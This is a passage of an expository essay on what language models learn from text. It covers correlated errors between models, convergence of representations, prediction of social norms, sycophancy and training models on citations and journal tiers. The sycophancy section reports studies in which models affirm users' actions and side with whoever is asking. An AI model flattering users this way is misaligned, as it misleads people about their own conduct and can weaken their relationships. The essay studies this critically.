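When some texts repeat an error, other texts usually dispute it, such as articles that debunk the superstition about mirrors. A model can represent more than it writes, so a false answer might show only that the prompt resembled text in which people repeat the superstition.

There is good evidence that models can learn more than their answers show. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 576 events from before its cutoff. The base model gave correct information about 6% of them. After supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, all with answers built from historical texts, it gave correct information about 21%. The fine-tuning examples are unlikely to have taught the model about that many events, so it had probably learned about most of them in pretraining. The difficulty of making a modern model forget what happened after 1913 also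 supports this, since its knowledge of later events persists even when the prompt calls for something else.

Prompting does not reliably bring out the better answer. In Lin and colleagues' test, the prompt that made GPT-3 more truthful did so mostly by making it say less. It did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was only 21% with the best prompt. Prompts that forbade inaccuracies made most summaries worse. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to give new evidence priority over old guidance, responses with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of responses that included the whole change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could easily be chance.

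There is less evidence on reasoning. DeepSeek R1, the only model in Thelwall's test chosen for its reasoning, recognized 12% of the retractions, while the other two recognized 16% and 18%. It also differed from them in many other ways, so this does not show that reasoning hurt. In principle, reasoning could help a model connect a paper with a scandal it has read about. But many of the models' answers justified a "no" by pointing out that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models did not try to make this connection.

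Retrieval, which puts the correction in front of the model, looks more promising. Thelwall's collection of supposedly sound articles accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine cases. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, 90% of Qwen3-4B's responses were closer in wording to the new recommendation than the old recommendation had been. But even with the right evidence in the prompt, the strongest model left out part of the change more than a fifth of the time. In practice a system must also find the right document, and Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which letting models search fixed outdated medical answers only to a limited extent.

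All of this depends on somebody having discovered the error and written about it, so it does little to correct errors in the interview notes of a company that never followed up on the applicants it rejected.

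## Whether agreement between models is a sign of truth

Models can share a belief because they learned it from the same text. This could mislead an employer that can't check its interviewers' beliefs and instead asks several companies' models, trusting an answer if they all give it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems to support this approach, since they predict that systems of very different designs will come to share beliefs, but they expect this to happen because reality corrects the wrong ones.

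Models can agree on a claim because it is true, or because the people who wrote their training text believed it. Models that learned from different repair logs and laboratory reports might agree that a certain glue fails under water because it does. They might also agree that a firm handshake predicts good work, but they could have learned this from interviewers who believe it, and they would agree just as readily if it were false.

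### From agreement to correctness

Agreement between models on an answer is evidence for it only if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, this holds if each model is right more often than wrong on questions of that kind and the models' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely. These are the two premises of Condorcet's jury theorem.

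The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates the need for independence in *Experts* (2001). If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their number adds nothing to the guru's credibility, and a rumor does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. In terms of probability, when model A has said X and model B then agrees, the odds that X is right are multiplied by

P(B says X | A says X, and X is right) / P(B says X | A says X, and X is wrong)

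If B always copies A, B will agree with A whether A is right or wrong, so B's agreement doesn't change the odds that A is right. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. It could fail when a follower chose a guru for good reasons, because that follower would have been less likely to follow a guru who was wrong. A developer that selects its training text carefully may be in a similar position.

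Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely at the start, and three models are each right 80% of the time. The odds that one model's answer is right are 4 to 1. If the models' errors are independent, each additional model that agrees multiplies those odds by 4.

Now suppose all three models repeat the same source on a fraction ρ of questions and answer independently on the rest. The source is also right 80% of the time. The correlation between any two models' errors is then ρ. All three are right with probability 0.8ρ + 0.512(1 − ρ), and all three are wrong with probability 0.2ρ + 0.008(1 − ρ).

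| Who gives the answer | Odds that it is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three models with independent errors | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three models with an error correlation of 0.56 | 5.8 to 1 | 85% |
| Three models that always repeat one source | 4 to 1 | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.56, the second model raises the odds from 4 to 5.6, and the third only from 5.6 to 5.8.

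The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers to a request was better. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual formula for correlated judgments, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.8.

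### How often models make the same mistake

Any two accurate models will agree on most questions, so researchers studying errors have to set the correct answers aside. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, a pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

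Agreement can easily exceed what random choice would produce, because people who write such tests try to make some of the wrong options tempting. Comparing models with people is more informative. In an experiment with news headlines, *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) used a statistic that is 0 for independent judges and approaches 1 when they are right and wrong on the same items. It averaged 0.39 for groups of people and 0.86 for groups of models.

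Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On HuggingFace, having the same developer raised a pair's rate of shared wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 8. On Helm, having the same developer raised the rate by only 2 points, while the rate was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

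Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a score that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5.

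Mistakes in the tests may explain part of this trend. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and appear to share an error. As models make fewer real errors, these cases make up a growing share of the apparent ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models supposedly got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, which could mean that the question was very misleading or that the key was wrong.

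The same doubt applies to Hossain and colleagues' figure. If 4% of their labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with 92% accuracy would still have a measured error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide it.

When models share errors, a vote among them achieves little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes from this that the group collectively "knows" the answer, but if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be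 right about as often.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, pooled 125 answers to each question from five models. None of their ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than asking a model once. They also tried Prelec's method, which looks for an informed minority by picking the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. The models rarely included such a minority, and on yes-or-no questions from a very difficult exam, the method picked the wrong answer 80% of the time.

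*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus among different models could select correct solutions to reasoning problems better than models trained to grade each step. The gain was larger when the models' errors had less in common. Asking one model repeatedly could give a more reliable estimate of how far to trust an answer, but lower accuracy, because the model repeated its own mistakes.

Shared errors are hard even to measure in fields with poor feedback. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models' deviations from the researchers' own ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Both figures probably exaggerate how much bias the models share, because comparing every model to the same standard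 itself creates correlation. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, and if a researcher underrates a résumé, every model will seem to overrate it.

A simulated job market avoids this problem because it needs no correct ratings. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 20 firms with the same job description each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but when all the firms reject the same people, no firm learns how they would have performed, so the models' shared judgment goes untested.

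### Agreement where no answer is right

Some requests have no correct answer, so the facts cannot explain why models agree on them. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and pairs of different models averaged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

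Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores are hard to interpret because answers to the same request resemble one another even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold they used for convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests some real sameness, but there were no human answers for comparison. A simple count is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. People use that metaphor too, so the models may be copying a human favorite, exaggerating it, or both.

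Models can agree without sharing facts or even misconceptions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The strings were new, so the models cannot have learned the answers from any text. They must have similar habits of response, such as favoring a letter that appears in the string.

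### A common picture of reality?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more encouraging explanation for agreement, which is that neural networks with different training data and purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Text and photographs are like two sets of shadows cast by the same events.

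"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to converge on similar representations of the world: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and training favors simple solutions.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models. Both kinds of model turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists. The researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar representations in a vision model, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the most similar representations in a language model. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbors that match. Better language models generally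 had higher scores. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, because a vision model trained only on pictures cannot have picked up writers' opinions from text. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for chance.

Huh and colleagues also proved that convergence occurs in an idealized case, for networks that learn which things occur together. The similarity that such a network gives to *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

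log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)]

If umbrellas appear in 2% of all scenes and 20% of rainy ones, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is 2.3. Text and pictures give the same values if each event has exactly one description and one picture.

Interview notes do not meet this condition. "Firm handshake" and "strong candidate" may appear together in the notes whatever the applicants are like, so networks trained on them would converge on the interviewers' habits. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them.

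Later tests weakened the evidence for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even for unrelated inputs. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbors, but the overall arrangement of their representations showed little sign of converging.

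In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of pictures and captions to search from 1,024 to 15 million, and the alignment score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many to choose from, a vision model can match a picture of a car with pictures of other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the picture's caption with captions about the same make. Scores stayed stable when the number of neighbors compared grew in proportion to the collection. Recent, stronger language models also did not show the steady rise in alignment that Huh and colleagues had reported.

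Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An item's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so models must agree on finer distinctions to score well on the larger test. Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend, and they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. There is good evidence that language and vision models agree on broad categories, such as which things are cars, but an employer choosing between two similar applicants needs much finer distinctions.

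### Separating the facts from the shared text

The best test uses outcomes that nobody knew when the text was written, especially outcomes that contradicted what most people had written. If models agree because of the facts, their shared answer should match the outcome rather than repeat what the writers said, as it would if they agreed because of the text. For example, a company could hire some applicants its interviewers wanted to reject, then check whether the models' shared ratings predicted how well those applicants worked or only matched the interviewers' notes.

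Researchers can also check whether the models' errors resemble those that people made earlier. Spiro compared the average bias of models and human forecasters in five subject areas. For questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the human biases, which is consistent with the models having inherited them. But with only five areas, this correlation could be due to chance, and for questions settled later it was −0.28.

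Models trained on text from different languages and periods would provide more independent evidence. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. It would share few sources with TypewriterLM, which was trained on mostly English text up to 1913. If both models produced the same description of how a fever develops, shared text would be an unlikely explanation.

The separation is difficult to verify. One test of the Chinese model measured how poorly it predicted histories of later years. Predictions also got worse for models whose training text did not end in 1840, including one trained on the histories used in the test. Luo and colleagues note a similar problem with asking a model about later events, since it may fail to recall an event that was in its training text. Even separate writers can share a bias because they are all human. If people everywhere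 overrate confident speakers, interview notes in every language will be biased toward them.

A more direct test would change what one model reads. Researchers could remove every statement about whether the glue holds under water but keep the repair logs. If the model still agreed with the others, it must have worked out the answer from the evidence. If they removed interviewers' opinions about handshakes, most companies' records would contain nothing else a model could use to find the answer.

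## Social judgment, where the standard is what people think

Whether it is rude to refuse a handshake depends almost entirely on what people think. If nearly everyone in a society considers the refusal rude, then it is rude there. By contrast, interviewers' opinions are only evidence about whether a firm handshake predicts good work, and every interviewer could be wrong.

This difference removes the main obstacle to learning from text, which is shared bias that averaging cannot remove. If the correct answer is the average opinion, people's individual differences from it cancel out and there is no shared bias. Text can still mislead if people write things they do not think, or if the people who write are not the people whose opinion counts.

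Many personal questions depend on both shared standards and the particular people involved. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding is asking mostly about shared standards, but may also want to know whether an apology will repair the relationship, which depends on the sister.

### 555 everyday scenarios

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, studied social norms, where the standard is people's opinion. They combined 37 behaviors, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants, all in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

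The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating of each scenario, and averaged its answers. They measured how far the model's estimates and each participant's ratings were from the human average, and later repeated the test with three newer models. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column, which uses rounded model estimates, is the fairer comparison.

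| Model | Average distance from the human average | Participants it beat | Participants it beat after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's largest miss was waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The other three models came within 1.2 points of the human rating, so this error was specific to GPT-4.5. But all four models rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points too high and mumbling there 2 to 3 points too low, and three of the four rated reading in church too low. Strimling and colleagues speculate that participants thought of hymns and scripture while the models treated reading as a private distraction from the service, and that films and novels exaggerate romance in cinemas.

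Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. Comparing every model with the same human average creates some correlation by itself, but with about 40 ratings per scenario, this should account for only about 0.1 of it, so most of the shared error comes from the models.

### What beating every participant means

The models had an easier task than the participants because they predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own views. The published standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a typical participant's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average. A participant who knew the average exactly could still be that far from it by disagreeing with it.

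By the same figures, the average rating from six randomly chosen people would be about as close to the full average as GPT-4.5 was, and the average from four would match Claude Sonnet 4. A model that matches a small panel is still useful, but it is less remarkable than one that understands manners better than anyone in the country.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that the comparison is still fair because people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared norm to be, not a personal preference. If so, much of the scatter in people's ratings is error, and the models make less of it. Asking people to predict the average, as the researchers propose, would settle the matter. A study of a different subject did give people and models the same task. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, both estimated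 how closely the answers to two personality questions go together. Its researchers averaged each predictor's errors, not its estimates, so the models got no advantage from averaging, and AI could still do better than people.

Social norms also suit a learner that averages what people write, because a norm is roughly a summary of what people endorse. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites a description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing".

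Averages hide disagreement, however. A mean rating of 4.5 could mean that most people are indifferent or that they are split between 0 and 9, and someone who wants to bring a dog to a dormitory lounge needs to know which. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models can predict this spread relatively well when prompted to, although they are poor at estimating their own error.

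Models are also less accurate about what people do when someone breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), they predicted more punishment and intervention than the human participants, who preferred restraint. Models with downloadable weights overestimated observers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%. This may be partly because people write about confronting someone who cut in line but seldom about letting it go.

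### Whose norms the text records

Strimling and colleagues' participants were all in the United States, which supplies a large share of the text that models learn from. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a much broader survey, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

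All four models made the societies look too similar. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the survey's. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the correlation between the estimated and surveyed ratings across societies would be 1 if the model had the pattern exactly right, but the average was between 0.23 and 0.33.

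The models did much better on judgments of kissing and flirting than on judgments of talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar than about other cultural differences. A travel guide may warn visitors about kissing in public, but few writers mention how a society feels about reading a newspaper on the bus. This explanation is provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviors.

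When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default ratings were further from the ratings Americans gave in the survey, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

Prompting in the local language raised the average correlation slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The researchers could not tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts did not elicit it.

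Norms also change, as Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) show in their report on the survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Because pretraining does not discount old text, a model may learn some norms that people have since relaxed.

### Advice that has consequences

Social judgment is harder to learn when it is meant to improve someone's life. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies.

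The advice was good by professional standards. The researchers worked with clinicians, occupational coaches and family counselors to build a filter for harmful advice. After reviewing the messages it flagged, they found that only 0.09% of all messages might have been harmful. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received some advice about their hobbies. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

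However, their well-being improved no more in the long run than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. Experts can approve of advice that does not produce the result they would hope for. The trial does not show that people give better advice, because no group talked to a human adviser. A single conversation may also be too little to change something as broad as well-being.

Trials of AI designed for mental health have found some benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial with students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but significantly faster among the students who used the AI. They also had more positive moods than the control group. These are outcomes in the students' lives, although they were self-reported.

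How useful people find an adviser is weaker evidence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it adapted its advice to them.

Persuasion provides faster feedback, since an experimenter can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. In a study of political persuasion that Akbulut and colleagues summarize, tailoring arguments to the listener had a small effect compared with the effects of model size, post-training and prompting for different rhetorical strategies. Another study they cite found that tailored messages were significantly more influential in areas such as marketing and health. Developers who wanted a persuasive model could measure changes in belief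 and train on them, without relying on what people have written about persuasion. Measuring whether the listener was better off for being persuaded would be much harder.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

A model that gives personal advice gets only the user's account of events, and it tends to side with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. The models affirmed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51%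 of cases.

The forum's verdict is only an opinion. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that their human answers probably reflect American norms. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study, includes a test that depends less on the community's view, presenting the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were in the right, so their answers depended on who was asking.

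In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that such answers affect what people intend to do. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to an agreeing model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read about an imagined conflict. Telling people the advice came from an AI did not reduce the effects.

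The experiments measured intentions, not whether any friendship recovered. Sycophancy may also have a longer-term effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirms its users' views with one that stays neutral, and reported the effect described in its title.

### Imitation or training on approval

Simple imitation does not explain why models side with the posters. The people who replied told the posters they were wrong, so a model that imitated those replies would do the same.

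Many researchers therefore blame preference tuning. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the agreeing models more and, in the live conversations, rated their answers about 9% higher in quality. Preference tuning turns such ratings into behavior. When it includes a penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal result gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) exp[*r*(*y*)/β]

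where *p* is the original probability, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally sides with the user 40% of the time, and the raters' taste for agreement makes the exponential term three times as large for those answers. The odds of agreement rise from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, so the model now agrees 67% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general version of this. Agreement grows if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highly rated answers that the original model produces.

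This shows that preference tuning can cause sycophancy, but not that it is the main cause in practice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers to questions from *ELEPHANT*, averaged over measures such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's account without question.

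| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Validation rose at that stage, but the base models already commonly accepted the user's framing. Across this and two other tests, preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

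Approval may still have had an indirect influence. Leading commercial models, already tuned on human preferences, wrote many of the worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. A small model that copies them could pick up a tendency to agree that came from the commercial models' raters. Yang and colleagues could not test this, because the developers of the commercial models do not publish their training methods.

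In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a claim about the answer. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. A model could learn this from human text, where professors are more often right about their subject. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

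In conversation, by contrast, the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when it had been confident. In the Tülu family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most, and preference tuning reduced the problem. These were factual questions with short answers, so the results may not apply to advice about a quarrel.

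The evidence suggests that human text teaches a model to take claims seriously, worked examples teach it to sound like an agreeable assistant, and ratings can strengthen that manner. The model may still be able to judge the user less favorably. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Those words contain no information about the user's conflict, so any criticism of the user that follows must draw on what the model had already learned.

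## Scientific taste learned from citations and journals

Scientific taste is the ability to judge and propose research ideas worth pursuing before anyone has the results. Editors, grant panels and doctoral students choosing a thesis topic all rely on it. Part of this judgment is social, like judging manners, because whether a question matters to a field depends largely on what its researchers care about. But whether a proposed drug works does not depend on their opinions, and a scientist may wait years or decades to learn whether an idea was good.

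Scientific fields leave long records of what they approved. Citations show which papers other researchers found worth mentioning. Journals leave an institutional trace, a record of what a field accepted, where, and at what rank. Two research groups trained models on such records in 2026, and a third trained models on the results of biology experiments.

### Predicting which paper gets cited

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, measure a paper's potential impact by its expected citations over all future years:

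*I*(*p*) = Σ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)]

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations that paper *p* receives in year *t*. Nobody can observe this total, so they used citation counts to date. From 2.1 million papers posted to a preprint archive through 2024, they made 720,341 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

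The model, Scientific Judge, reads the two papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each answer with other answers to the same question, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. As in RLVR, a program can check every answer, but the correct answer depends on what other researchers chose to cite.

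In the main test, each model judged 1,000 new pairs of papers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that always picked the first paper would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25%. Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 69.7% before training and 82.7% after it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that gain came from no longer choosing by position, as it mostly had before training.

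OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%. The trained Qwen model's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). Still, after training, a fairly small open model roughly matched a leading commercial one. By contrast, *TastyBench* found leading models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers collect citations. The results may differ because *TastyBench* tested weaker models, or because the clear citation gaps in Tong and colleagues' pairs made their test easier.

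Training raised the 30B model's score from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training data ended. The gains persisted on papers published after the release of Tong and colleagues' base models, so memorization of how those papers fared cannot alone explain them. Part of the skill transferred between fields. Training the 30B model only on computer science raised its physics score from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on all fields raised it to 81.2%.

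Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train another model to propose ideas. That model read a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

Three leading models evaluated the result by voting on which ideas had more potential impact. They preferred the trained 30B model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training had never learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on citation data. The trained model's ideas beat the three voting models' own ideas 54.2% of the time on average, but beat those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro only 43.0% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and because different models tend to share errors,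 the votes are also weak evidence of what human scientists would think of them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what the same fields published in 2026. The proposals used the fields' tasks and methods but rarely matched the specific approaches that scientists went on to pursue. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the real papers, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities the field had missed. But the experts were judging ideas without results, and may have shared their field's blind spots.

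### Sorting research pitches by journal

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations to teach models scientific taste. Citations take years to build up, partly reflect the journal's prestige and the author's contacts, and aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea deserves attention. They therefore used the publication decision itself, based on which journal accepted the work.

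One study sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. It reduced each article to a short pitch giving the research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. It then trained a model to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. Management, the field it covered most closely, had 4,479 training examples.

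The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same pitches as the models.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading models of early 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| Best of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
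| Individual experts, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B | 59.2% |

The figure for the expert majority leaves out 31 of the 120 pitches because the vote on them was tied. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, which is too few to remove much noise. But a panel of 174 junior researchers, with about 21 ratings per pitch, reached only 40.8% by majority vote, so more raters would probably not have closed the gap.

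The experts hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They seem to have shared a rough sense of quality but drawn the lines between tiers in different places. The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they had seen thousands of examples of where Gong and colleagues drew them.

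The leading models instead used too few of the tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier, and six of the 11 models never called a pitch "limited". Gong and colleagues blame preference tuning for this leniency. Their explanation is plausible, since raters like agreeable answers, but they did not compare the models with versions from before that tuning.

Fine-tuning improved accuracy in all eight fields. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models were more accurate when they were more confident, and were right 94.6% of the time on average for the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest. Gong and colleagues suggest using the models to handle clear cases quickly, so that human reviewers can spend their time on the uncertain ones.

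Written reasoning did not improve accuracy. In management, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing a tier reached 40.3% accuracy, while all four models trained to give the tier directly reached at least 55.0%. GPT-5.5, without special training, was slightly less accurate across the eight fields when it reasoned at length (31.2% against 32.3%). Gong and colleagues think editors' standards are tacit, meaning people can apply them but cannot put them into words. This may be right, but Scientific Judge also reasons in writing and learned well from far more examples, so the failure may be specific to one training setup.

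### Scoring beliefs against experimental results

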